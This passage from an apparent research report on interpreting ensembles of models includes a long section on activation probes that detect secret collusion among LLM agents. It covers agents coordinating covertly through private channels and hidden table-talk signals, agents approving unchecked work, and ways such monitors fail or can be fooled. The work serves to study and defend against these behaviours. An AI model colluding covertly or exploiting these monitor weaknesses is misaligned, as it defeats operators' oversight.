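The probes' raw scores have no common unit, so the inspector has to rescale them before comparing members. Mohsin and Rahman did this with the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of the scores in harmless cases:

$$z = \frac{s - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Suppose the first network's harmless scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second network's have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. On a new scan, the networks score 5 and 15. Subtracting each network's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives 3 and 1, so the first network's result is much more unusual even though its raw score is lower. Networks trained separately therefore each need their own mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$.

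Finally, the inspector combines the rescaled scores into one number and sets a threshold for the alarm.

### Maximum, mean or likelihood ratio

The two simplest combining rules take the highest score or the average score. A third uses *likelihood ratios*. A member's likelihood ratio is the probability of its score if the property is present, divided by the probability of the same score if it is absent. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 in harmless cases and on 2 when the property is present. The ratio for member $i$ is then

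$$L_i = e^{2z_i - 2}.$$

If the members' scores are independent, the ratio for a subgroup is the product of its members' ratios. The researcher usually doesn't know which subgroup to suspect, so they can take either the largest or the average ratio over all possible subgroups. For a property that requires at least two members, such as secret cooperation, a group of four has 11 possible subgroups and a group of ten has 1,013.

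| Members' scores | Maximum | Mean | Largest ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 | 54.6 | 17.0 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 54.6 | 6.8 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The three groups have the same mean but very different maxima. We can compare the rules by how often harmless groups reach these values. With four independent members, 2.3% of harmless groups have a mean of at least 1. About 0.01% have a maximum of at least 4, 8.8% have a maximum of at least 2, and 50% have a maximum of at least 1. The maximum is therefore much better at detecting the first group, where one member stands out, and the mean is better for the other two. The likelihood ratios miss the third group because they are based on affected members scoring around 2. On that basis, a score of 1 is equally probable for affected and unaffected members, so it counts as no evidence, however many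 members share it.

Rose and colleagues show that taking the maximum score is a likelihood-ratio rule when a single member's score has shifted upward by an unknown amount $\delta$. The log-likelihood ratio for a member with score $z$ is $\delta z - \delta^2/2$. This is largest at $\delta = z$, where it equals $z^2/2$, so the highest positive score gives the strongest evidence. If instead a known number of members have all shifted by the same amount, the rule is the mean of the top scorers minus the mean of the rest.

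They know of no rule that works best for every group size and signal strength, and they suspect that none exists. Their derivations also assume that the members' scores are independent, which is doubtful when members read each other's messages.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose ten members each have a probe with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one flag is enough to raise the alarm. If the flags are independent, the system raises a false alarm in

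$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

of harmless cases. To bring this down to 1%, each probe's rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. On the bell curve from the last example, the threshold for each member rises from 2.33 to 3.09, so a member that scores 2.5 would trigger an alarm alone but not in a group of ten.

Real members are rarely independent. If all ten probes always gave false alarms on the same cases, the system's false-alarm rate would stay at 1%. The researcher can avoid estimating this dependence by running the whole system on harmless cases, recording the combined score for each case and using those scores to set the threshold.

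This takes a lot of harmless cases. The standard procedure that Mohsin and Rahman used needs at least 99 to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 999 to guarantee 0.1%. The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor on a language model's activations with a target rate of 10%. Its threshold was the fifth-highest of the maximum scores from 100 harmless cases, which leaves a good safety margin. The monitor still raised an alarm in 14 of 75 new harmless cases, or 19%. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the first 100, the chance of 14 or more alarms would have been about 0.2%.

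A small test can also make a monitor look more reliable than it is. At a stricter threshold, the same monitor raised no false alarms in the 75 cases, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate still extended to 4.8%.

### Probing groups for secret collusion

Rose and colleagues applied this approach to groups of four *agents*, language models that each have their own role and instructions. They wanted to detect secret collusion, in which some agents covertly work together toward an outcome that the operator didn't approve. In the collusion runs, two agents received secret instructions to steer the group and could coordinate in a private channel. In the control runs, all four were honest.

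They used three test sets:

- **Committee decisions:** 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine, law and hiring, in which the agents discuss two options and vote.
- **New tasks:** 36 scenarios of six kinds, including code review, stock analysis and news reporting. The agents work in different formats, often without a vote.
- **Hidden signals:** 20 games of blackjack in which one player passes information about the cards to a partner through ordinary table talk.

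Rose and colleagues trained a linear probe on the committee runs to separate colluding agents from honest ones, then applied it to the other two sets without retraining. They compared five ways of combining the agents. Three use only the probe scores: the maximum, the top two minus the rest, and a small classifier that takes that difference and the mean, variance and range of the scores. The other two use the agents' full activations. One sorts the agents by probe score, concatenates their activations and trains a classifier on the result. The other measures how similar the agents' activations are.

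The table gives the AUROC for each rule, with the new tasks first and the hidden signals second.

| Combining rule | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
| Top two minus rest | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Classifier on the scores | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
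| Sorted activations | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Similarity | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

On the hidden signals, the best rule for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00. No rule was best throughout. Similarity was the weakest rule on the new tasks for three models and the strongest for the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B. (That model's average covers only three of the six kinds of task, because its agents produced no usable collusion runs in the others.)

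Monitors that read only the text did worse at detecting the hidden signals unless they had examples of that specific behavior. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 11 of the 20 collusion games, with no false alarms, when given examples from the committee runs, and all 20 when given examples of collusion at blackjack.

A rule with a high AUROC can still miss most collusion when few false alarms are allowed. With Llama-3.1-70B on the new tasks, the best rule detected only 38% of the collusion runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detection was also harder in larger groups. When Rose and colleagues put two colluders in a group of eight Qwen agents instead of four, the AUROC of the maximum-score rule on the new tasks fell from 0.84 to 0.51. With more honest agents, it is more likely that one of them will score high by accident, although rules that don't depend on a single high score also did worse.

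These agents were all instructed to collude, but Rose and colleagues also tested the probe in a setting without such instructions. Two agents reviewed each other's work, but a software fault prevented them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved the work anyway. The three rules that use only probe scores performed at chance (0.49 to 0.51), while similarity reached 0.64 and the sorted activations reached 0.73. The agents mentioned coordinating in only 2 of the 229 rounds, and Rose and colleagues caution that some approvals may have been poor judgment rather than collusion.

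### Were the agents separate networks?

In Rose and colleagues' study, the agents within each group were copies of one model with different prompts. They trained one probe per model and used it on all four agents, which works only if the agents share the same internal coordinates. By this report's definition, such a group is one network run several times, not an ensemble. Mohsin and Rahman also used copies of one model in their main tests.

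This affects which results carry over to a true ensemble. A rule that combines probe scores works for any members, provided each has its own probe and scale, but the two rules that use full activations require the members to be copies of one network. The similarity between two networks' activations is meaningless if the networks have different coordinates, and sorting the agents would put different networks' activations in the same position from one case to the next. For GPT-OSS-20B, the similarity rule reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the hidden signals, while the best rule based on scores reached only 0.74. When the two agents reviewed each other's work, the signs of uninstructed collusion came only from the two rules that require copies.

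For groups that mix several models, Xu and colleagues specify a separate detector for each model, built in that model's own activation space. Their method scales the model's activations from harmless runs to the same length, averages them, and flags an agent whose activations point in a sufficiently different direction from that average. About 50 harmless runs were enough for nearly full performance, but setting the alarm threshold also takes examples of attacks. The detector was over 97% accurate with each of four models, but Xu and colleagues assume in their formulas that every agent in a group runs on the same model.

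Rose and colleagues tried one probe across two unrelated models in a second test of uninstructed collusion. They trained the probe on Qwen3-32B, whose layers have 5,120 activations, and applied it to GPT-OSS-120B, whose layers have 2,880, by cutting off the excess. The five rules scored between 0.55 and 0.74, and the top two minus the rest did best. They call the test exploratory, and it is weak evidence that anything transferred, because only four agents showed the behavior and there was no reason to expect the two models' coordinates to match.

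### Agents that receive the instruction and refuse it

In these experiments, every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do. Rose and colleagues tried to rule out such shortcuts by varying the scenarios and by training a second probe to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents. The second probe scored near chance, but neither half had received the instruction, so this control could not show whether the first probe relied on it.

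Mohsin and Rahman added agents that receive the same instruction but refuse it. Their prompts add a sentence saying that they have decided not to take part. Mohsin and Rahman ran 300 committee discussions with these agents. Each group had three to eight members, and any number of them, but not all, could be refusers.

A probe trained by the published method could not separate colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46, about chance. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt Xu and colleagues' detector, whose code was not public. Their version flagged 88% of the colluders, 85% of the refusers and only 19% of the agents with no special instructions.

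Including refusers among the harmless training examples raised the AUROC to 1.00, but the probe could have achieved that by detecting the extra refusal sentence. Mohsin and Rahman therefore removed the instruction, the refusal sentence and the private messages from the context, ran the model over the same public messages and scored the new activations. The AUROC fell to 0.61. In three repetitions, with a code-review task and two other models, it fell from about 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80. Most, but not all, of the probe's success had come from the prompt.

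In this test, the context without the instruction is unlike anything in the probe's training data, which could lower the score by itself. A second comparison avoids this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged. It compares groups of agents that acted on an instruction to collude with groups that received the instruction but never acted on it. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe flagged 90% of the groups that acted and 59% of those that didn't.

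### Free choices and goals trained into the weights

To test whether the activations contain the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction and told them they could choose whether to follow it. 1,802 agents joined in and 560 refused. A probe trained on these two groups can't rely on the instruction, because every agent received it. The table compares this probe with the one trained on refusers.

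| Comparison | Probe trained on refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, instruction present | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join or refuse | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Goal trained into the weights, compared with honest training | 0.995 | 0.928 |

The free-choice probe kept more of its accuracy without the instruction, so the activations contain some information about the decision. The probe is still weak, since its best version detected only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. More training examples didn't help. Its most common mistake was to flag agents that coordinated in private for honest reasons.

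For the last row of the table, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction. They fine-tuned one version of the model on the replies of colluders and another on the replies of honest coordinators, then gave both the same honest prompt. Agents running the first version voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, and agents running the second never did. The probe trained on refusers distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.995, and with 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for that option in public.

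These are the only groups in the two collusion studies whose members had different weights. The same probe could be used on them all because both versions came from the same base model. However, at a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on the earlier data, the probe flagged 21% of the groups with honest fine-tuning and 28% of the groups with no fine-tuning. New weights can't be the whole explanation, since the groups with no fine-tuning had none. The free-choice probe gave no false alarms at its own threshold but detected only 14% of the groups with the trained-in goal.

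The 0.995 figure may also overstate how well the probe detects a goal. The two versions learned from different replies, so the probe may respond partly to the colluders' writing style. Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge they can't rule this out.

### Controls for any group monitor

Mohsin and Rahman turn their tests into a list of controls. Some test whether a monitor detects more than the prompt, by including agents that refuse, removing the instruction, or comparing agents that have the same prompt but make different choices. Another uses agents with goals trained into their weights to test whether the monitor works without a prompt. The remaining controls address other shortcuts.

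| Control | Problem it exposes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score the group before it votes | The outcome gives the answer away | A rule that only looks for votes for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and detects nothing before it |
| Train a classifier on message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size | Surface differences are enough | AUROC of 0.883 against agents with no instruction, 0.542 against refusers |
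| Build the best possible reader of the agents' public positions | Text monitors had little evidence to find | It detects 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 86% for the probe |
| Test the threshold on a new task | The false-alarm rate changes | A 1% threshold gives 2.5% or 4.0%, depending on the direction of transfer |

The third control changes how to interpret comparisons between probes and text monitors. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote, so no reader of the agents' public positions could have detected those attempts. The probe's advantage came largely from its access to activations that the private instruction had shaped. This access can be useful, for instance if an attacker has hidden an instruction from the operator in one member's input. But detecting the effect of an instruction is different from detecting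 that the members decided to collude.

### What the scores establish about a group

With suitable controls, probing each member can identify which ones stand out, even if the researcher doesn't know how many to look for. Mohsin and Rahman did this with a *scan statistic*, which compares the mean score of each possible subgroup $G$ with the mean of everyone else and adjusts for their sizes:

$$S(G) = \frac{\bar z_G - \bar z_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{1/|G| + 1/|\text{rest}|}}$$

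For any given size, the best subgroup consists of the top scorers, so a group of eight requires only seven comparisons. Before the vote, this rule identified the colluders exactly. It detected 76% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 86% for the maximum, which identifies only one suspect. The scores mostly reflected the instruction, so the rule was largely identifying the agents that had received it.

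Several members can have high scores without working together. Mohsin and Rahman also ran agents that received the collusion instruction but were told to act alone. Probes on later layers flagged almost all of these agents, so Mohsin and Rahman chose layers nearer the middle. Two agents that pursue the same goal independently can produce the same pair of scores as two that coordinate. When they do, no rule that uses only those scores can distinguish the two cases.

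The scores also don't show that the members use what the probe detects, since information can be decodable without being used. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by deleting the probe's direction from the colluders' activations while they wrote. Collusion succeeded in 26% of these runs, compared with 41% normally and 43% with a random direction deleted. The direction therefore contributed to the behavior, but it wasn't sufficient, because adding it to refusers didn't make them collude. In an ensemble of different networks, the researcher would have to repeat this test in each member.

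Showing that the members coordinated requires evidence about what they communicated to each other. Rose and colleagues' stricter definition of collusion includes the causal condition that the agent would not have taken the harmful action without some message from the group. They dropped this condition from their experiments because a monitor can't always rerun the system, though they note that their committee tests would allow it. A researcher who can rerun a group could remove one flagged member's messages and check whether the others still act the same way.

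## Do the members of an ensemble give the same explanation?

Several experiments show that networks that differ only in their random seed can give the same answer to the same input and still have very different attributions. An inspector who has computed an attribution map for one of the hospital's three networks therefore can't safely assume that it applies to the other two, even though all three have the same architecture, training data and accuracy.

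### Same predictions, different gradients

The early evidence dates from 2021, when Black, Leino and Fredrikson, in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that two classifiers can agree on every label and have unrelated gradients. For example, suppose network 1 has the score $x_1$ and answers yes when it is positive. Network 2 has the score $\sin(x_2) + 2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $\sin(x_2) - 2$ when $x_1$ is negative, with a steep slope through zero joining the two pieces. The networks always give the same answer. But away from the slope, network 1's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and network 2's is $(0, \cos x_2)$, so a saliency map of network 2 credits only the feature that doesn't affect its answer. (Integrated gradients would give $x_1$ a score of about 4 if the baseline were on the other side of the slope, because the path would then cross it.)

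To see whether this happens in practice, they trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets, changing only the random seed, and compared the five features with the largest gradients. The table gives the average overlap between two networks on the same input and, for comparison, between two different inputs to the same network. The last column is the share of test inputs on which at least two of the compared networks gave different labels.

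| Dataset | Same input, different networks | Different inputs, same network | Inputs with any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure detection | 12% | 14% | 6.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 26% | 0% | 6.1% |
| German Credit | 27% | 20% | 57.0% |
| Colorectal tissue images | 63% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Warfarin dosing | 67% | 37% | 9.8% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 76% | 55% | 8.2% |
| Adult income | 83% | 46% | 8.7% |

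The seizure data show most clearly that networks' explanations can differ even when their predictions agree. The networks were about 97% accurate and agreed on 94% of the inputs, but two networks' explanations of the same input were slightly less similar than one network's explanations of two unrelated inputs.

Black and colleagues responded with ensembles that sometimes decline to answer. The ensemble counts the votes for the two most popular labels and abstains if a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven more than 5% of the time. Ten networks choosing between two labels therefore need a vote of at least 9 to 1, because a coin would produce a split at least that uneven 2.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for 8 to 2. Five networks can never answer, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance 6.3% of the time. With ten networks, no two ensembles gave conflicting answers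 on any test input. They abstained on 2.6% to 5.9% of inputs in six datasets and on 29.1% in German Credit. The method guarantees only that an answer is very likely to be the one that most networks trained this way would give, and that answer can still be wrong.

Averaging the members' gradients also made the explanations more consistent. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied how many networks this takes. They trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, varying only the random starting weights. By their strictest measure, two explanations matched if they had the same top five features with the same signs. On home-equity loan data, using gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, explanations from two single networks matched 6% of the time, and those from two ensembles of four networks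 matched 25% of the time. On the easiest dataset, using plain gradients, the match rate rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of 20.

Ley and colleagues also found ways to get consistency with less computation, such as adding random noise to the weights of trained networks and including the altered copies in the ensemble. The resulting explanations are of a different ensemble from the original, so they don't help an inspector whose system is already in use. Ley and colleagues observed that explanations could keep getting more similar as the noise made the networks less accurate. In the extreme case, networks that ignore their input have identical attributions, because every score is zero.

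### Ten networks that predict height

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, measured the variation on a much larger input. They trained ten networks with the same architecture and settings to predict people's height from more than half a million genetic variants, using data from about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. In describing the training, they give the shuffling of the data as the only difference between the networks, but they later also mention random starting weights.

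For each network $m$ and variant $j$, they computed attributions $A_{m,i,j}$ for about 33,000 held-out participants, dropped the signs and averaged:

$$S_{m,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |A_{m,i,j}|$$

The *relative standard deviation* of a variant is the standard deviation of its ten scores divided by their mean. The median over all variants was 0.38 for plain gradients and 0.45 to 0.46 for integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. Averaging each method over noisy copies of the input brought all four medians to between 0.41 and 0.43. In smaller ensembles of five networks with two hidden layers instead of three, the medians were 0.29 to 0.34.

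Reynolds and Pan call this variability moderate, but their measure has limits. It ignores signs, so if a variant scores +0.02 in five networks and −0.02 in the other five, its spread is zero even though the scores conflict on whether the variant makes people taller. The measure also depends on the scale. In a supplementary table that appears to use absolute units, plain gradients are the most variable method instead of the least.

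The 0.45 also needs a comparison with chance. Suppose a variant has no real effect, and each network gives it a random weight from a bell curve centered on zero. The absolute values of those weights have a relative standard deviation of 0.76, so 0.45 is more than halfway from perfect agreement to noise. This calculation assumes the networks are roughly linear. If a network's gradients differ a lot between people, averaging over 33,000 people can make even random scores look consistent.

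Most of the variants included in the median probably matter little for height. In a separate test, Reynolds and Pan trained one network with a decoy for every real variant, made by shuffling genetic data among participants. From the number of decoys in the top-ranked fifth, they estimated that only 24% to 36% of the real variants in that fifth had a true association with height. The median variant ranks far below them. Training ten networks with decoys would show how much spread to expect from variants that carry no information about height.

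The sources of randomness in the ten networks' training also matter. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source in each pool: the starting weights, the order of the data, or the units switched off at random during training. They compared the top features of networks that predicted the same class. On tabular data, different starting weights generally produced the least overlap. If Reynolds and Pan's networks all began from the same weights, the explanations of fully independent networks would probably vary more.

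### What averaging does to the spread

If the members' scores deviate independently from a common mean, averaging $M$ of them divides the spread by $\sqrt{M}$. Ten networks reduce a relative spread of 0.45 to

$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.14.$$

This may still be too much variation to rank features reliably. Suppose two variants have true mean scores of 1.0 and 1.2, each with a relative spread of 0.45 and normally distributed deviations. A single network ranks them in the wrong order 39% of the time, and an average of ten networks 18%. It takes 34 networks to reduce this to 5%.

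The calculation applies to averages of unsigned scores like Reynolds and Pan's. The attribution of an averaged output is, by the linearity axiom, an average of signed scores, which can cancel each other out.

If the deviations of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$, a spread of $s$ falls only to

$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, ten networks reduce 0.45 to 0.24, and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.20. These correlations arise when members share something random, such as their starting weights or a base model they were all fine-tuned from.

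Shared training data cause a different problem, because networks with separate seeds can vary independently around an average that is wrong. If most of the hospital's portable scans came from very sick patients, all the networks may learn to rely on signs of the portable machine. Their attributions will then differ little, and averaging them won't remove the shared mistake.

Even language models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three models with equally large errors reduces the typical error by 8%, rather than the 42% expected if their errors were independent. These figures describe predictions, and the correlation between attributions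 could be higher or lower.

### When the average describes no member

Suppose the portable machine always prints a label in the corner of the scan and an arrow at the edge. A network can learn to use either one. If five networks have attributions of $(4, 0)$ for the label and the arrow, and five have $(0, 4)$, the average is $(2, 2)$. In a large enough ensemble, retraining would hardly change this average, even though each network relies on only one of the marks.

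*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) states this conflict as a theorem about feature rankings. It calls a ranking *faithful* if it follows a model's own attributions, *stable* if it is the same for every retrained model, and *complete* if it orders every pair of features. No ranking can be all three if some models rank the label above the arrow and others do the reverse. If a complete ranking puts the label first, a stable one must do so for every model, which makes it unfaithful to those that rely more on the arrow. A computer has checked the proof. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this kind of instability.

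Caraker and colleagues give up completeness. They average each feature's attributions over many models and treat two features as tied unless their averages differ by at least about twice the standard error of the difference.

Whether such a tie is misleading depends on the system in use. For an ensemble that averages its outputs, $(2, 2)$ is correct, because removing either mark lowers the system's output by 2. But if the hospital uses only one of the ten networks, removing the label lowers the output by either 4 or 0, so the average is wrong for that network. The average is also wrong if a router sends each scan to a single member.

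Using one model's explanation for another is risky even if their outputs are close. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) examined an ensemble of 60 pruned networks that predicts how authentic people find an image. LIME surrogates accounted for about 60% to 70% of the variation in the ensemble's predictions on altered images, but their attribution maps correlated with the ensemble's own at only 0.5 to 0.6.

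### Disagreement as a signal

When an ensemble's members disagree, their disagreement gives the inspector information that a single output doesn't contain. The hospital networks' answers of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10 have the same average as three answers of 0.40, but they are worth checking again because one network disagrees with the other two.

Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, uses a standard measure of this disagreement,

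$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the possible answers are equally likely. On the hospital scan, the entropy of the average is 0.97 bits and the members' average entropy is 0.82, so the disagreement is 0.15 bits. If all three networks answered 0.40, it would be zero. Researchers interpret $I$ as uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, which more training data could reduce. The members' own entropy represents noise that would remain.

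If two members give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement is much weaker evidence that both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of tests and 42% on another. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

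Disagreement can also shrink without any gain in knowledge. Kirsch shows that if each member is itself an ensemble, the members become more alike as those inner ensembles grow, and their disagreement approaches zero on every input. Wider networks had a similar effect. Kirsch trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. The average disagreement fell from 0.23 for the narrowest networks to 0.11 for networks 128 times as wide, while accuracy on digits stayed at about 98%. The AUROC for separating clothing from digits by disagreement rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.85, but a fixed alarm threshold would have missed more of the clothing as the networks widened. Kirsch also recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting single large networks into smaller ones, so one network can provide a version of this signal with extra work.

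Ley and colleagues cite earlier work by Brunet and colleagues, which found that neither conflicting predictions nor high uncertainty reliably indicates conflicting explanations. An inspector therefore has to compare the networks' attribution maps as well. Different maps are a reason to investigate, but Apicella and colleagues caution that they don't prove that the networks work by different causal mechanisms.

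### Choosing a combining rule that preserves the explanation

Someone designing an ensemble can choose members that are partly interpretable and a combining rule that keeps them so. Kook, Götschi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep interpretable ensembles*, did this for models that add up separate effects. One of their examples predicts whether a skin lesion is malignant from an image and the patient's age. In simplified form, member $m$ computes

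$$\log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} = \eta_m(\text{image}) + \beta_m \times \text{age},$$

where $\eta_m$ is a neural network and $\beta_m$ is a single number. The left side is the *log-odds* of malignancy. Raising the age by one unit multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_m}$, whatever the image.

An ordinary ensemble averages the probabilities $p_m$, so this simple relationship no longer holds. Suppose that for one image, two members have log-odds of $-4 + 0.6 \times \text{age}$ and $-2 + 1.0 \times \text{age}$, with age in standard deviations from some reference age. If the system averages their probabilities, no single number describes the effect of age, because raising age from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by 2.4, while raising it from 3 to 4 multiplies them by only 1.6.

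Kook and colleagues average the log-odds instead. The ensemble's log-odds are then $-3 + 0.8 \times \text{age}$, and each unit of age multiplies the odds by $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$ at any age. The ensemble has the same form as its members, and its coefficient is the average of theirs. Attributions of the log-odds also average exactly, without the changing weights that log-probabilities required in an ordinary ensemble. On the hospital scan, however, this rule gives a probability of 0.35 instead of 0.40.

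In their tests on the skin-lesion data and on a set of face images labeled by age group, ensembles of five networks with this change were about as accurate as ordinary ones. They also proved that such an ensemble never does worse than its members do on average when scored by log-likelihood, the usual measure.

The method requires all members to have the same additive structure and use the same scale, such as log-odds. The outcome must be binary or have a natural order, like age groups or revenue, which rules out a choice among unordered diagnoses. Any networks that output probabilities for such an outcome can be combined in this way, but the combined model has readable coefficients only if its members do. The image term is still an average of several neural networks, so interpreting it requires attribution or another tool.

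The additive structure can also be wrong. On the face images, models that let the image affect the outcome more flexibly predicted better, so the simpler, more readable additive form didn't fit the data well.

Readable coefficients make the members easy to compare. If five members' age coefficients are close, the random seed has little influence on the estimated effect of age. But the members can agree on a coefficient that depends on a choice they share, such as which inputs to include. In the face data, the coefficient for being female changed sign when Kook and colleagues added the image to the model, possibly because the image already reveals a person's sex.

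## Can separate networks be given a shared layer afterwards?

Researchers can build common coordinates for existing networks whose own coordinates don't match. They can fit a linear map between two networks, describe each input by its distances to a fixed set of examples, or train one dictionary of features for several models. An inspector can then reuse a probe or a feature label from one network on another. These methods don't change the networks, so the shared layer exists only in the inspector's analysis. A more drastic option is to replace the ensemble with a single network.

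### A linear map between two networks

*Stitching* fits a map that turns one network's activations into an estimate of another's. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this for pairs of language models of different sizes from the same family. They took a layer in the smaller model A, found the layer in the larger model B that correlated best with it, and ran both models on the same text. They then fitted a map up, $T_\uparrow$, and a map down, $T_\downarrow$, each consisting of a matrix and a constant. For each token, the quantity to minimize was

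$$\|T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B\|^2 + \|T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A\|^2 + \alpha\,\|T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)) - h_A\|^2 + \alpha\,\|T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)) - h_B\|^2,$$

up to constant factors. The first two terms measure how well each map predicts the other model's activations. The last two, weighted by $\alpha$, measure how well the maps undo each other. None of this requires labels.

If $T_\downarrow(h) = Ph + c$, a probe trained on A with weights $w$ and constant $b$ gives B the score

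$$w \cdot (P h_B + c) + b = (P^\top w) \cdot h_B + (w \cdot c + b).$$

This is an ordinary linear probe on B's own activations, with new weights $P^\top w$. A linear probe trained directly on B with enough labels would therefore find anything that stitching can, so stitching only saves the work of collecting those labels.

Chen and colleagues also tested the maps by running the early layers of one model, converting the activations, and finishing the computation in the other model. The table gives the average loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better.

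| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Starts small, ends large | Starts large, ends small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every stitched model performed worse than both of the models it combined, though Chen and colleagues describe the performance as close to the originals'. When the computation started in the 2B Gemma model and ended in the 9B one, the loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 2.5.

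Converted activations worked better as input to probes than as input to a network's remaining layers. On eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model and applied to converted activations from the larger one was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model. A probe needs the conversion to preserve only a few directions, while the remaining layers may use all of them.

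An inspector could stitch an ensemble of five by picking one member as a reference and fitting a map from each of the other four into its coordinates. Anything the reference doesn't represent would then be hard to see in the others. Chen and colleagues' models came from the same family and had the same training data, which should make them easier to match than models from different developers.

### Distances to shared examples

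*Relative representations*, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, need no fitted map. The inspector picks $k$ example inputs, called *anchors*, and runs them through every network. Each new input $x$ then gets one coordinate per anchor, which measures how far apart the network places the two:

$$r(x) = \bigl[s(h(x), h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ s(h(x), h(a_k))\bigr], \qquad s(u, v) = \arccos\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

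The function $s$ is the angle between two lists of activations. Coordinate 40 is always the angle to anchor 40, however many activations a network has.

Averaging the hidden layers of the toy network and its copy with swapped hidden units made the inputs $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ indistinguishable. If the only anchor is the input $(0, 2)$, its activations are $(0, 2)$ in the original network and $(2, 0)$ in the swapped one. In both networks, the activations for $(2, 1)$ are 18.4 degrees from the anchor's, and those for $(1, 3)$ are 0 degrees from them. The average of the two networks' coordinates still separates the inputs, because swapping units, like rotating the activations, doesn't change angles.

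Other harmless changes do alter the angles. If someone triples the first hidden unit's activation and divides its output weight by three, the network still computes the same function, but its activations for $(2, 1)$ become $(3, 3)$, and the angle to the anchor becomes 45 degrees. A fitted linear map would correct for this, but a relative representation doesn't.

Bakker and Louizos used the method to move probes between language models. They joined the residual-stream activations from all of a model's layers into one list before measuring angles, so they didn't have to decide which layers in one model correspond to which in the other. They trained a linear probe on one model's coordinates and applied it unchanged to another's, using 300 anchors for questions and mathematics and 600 for safety monitoring. The new model only had to process the anchors once, without labels.

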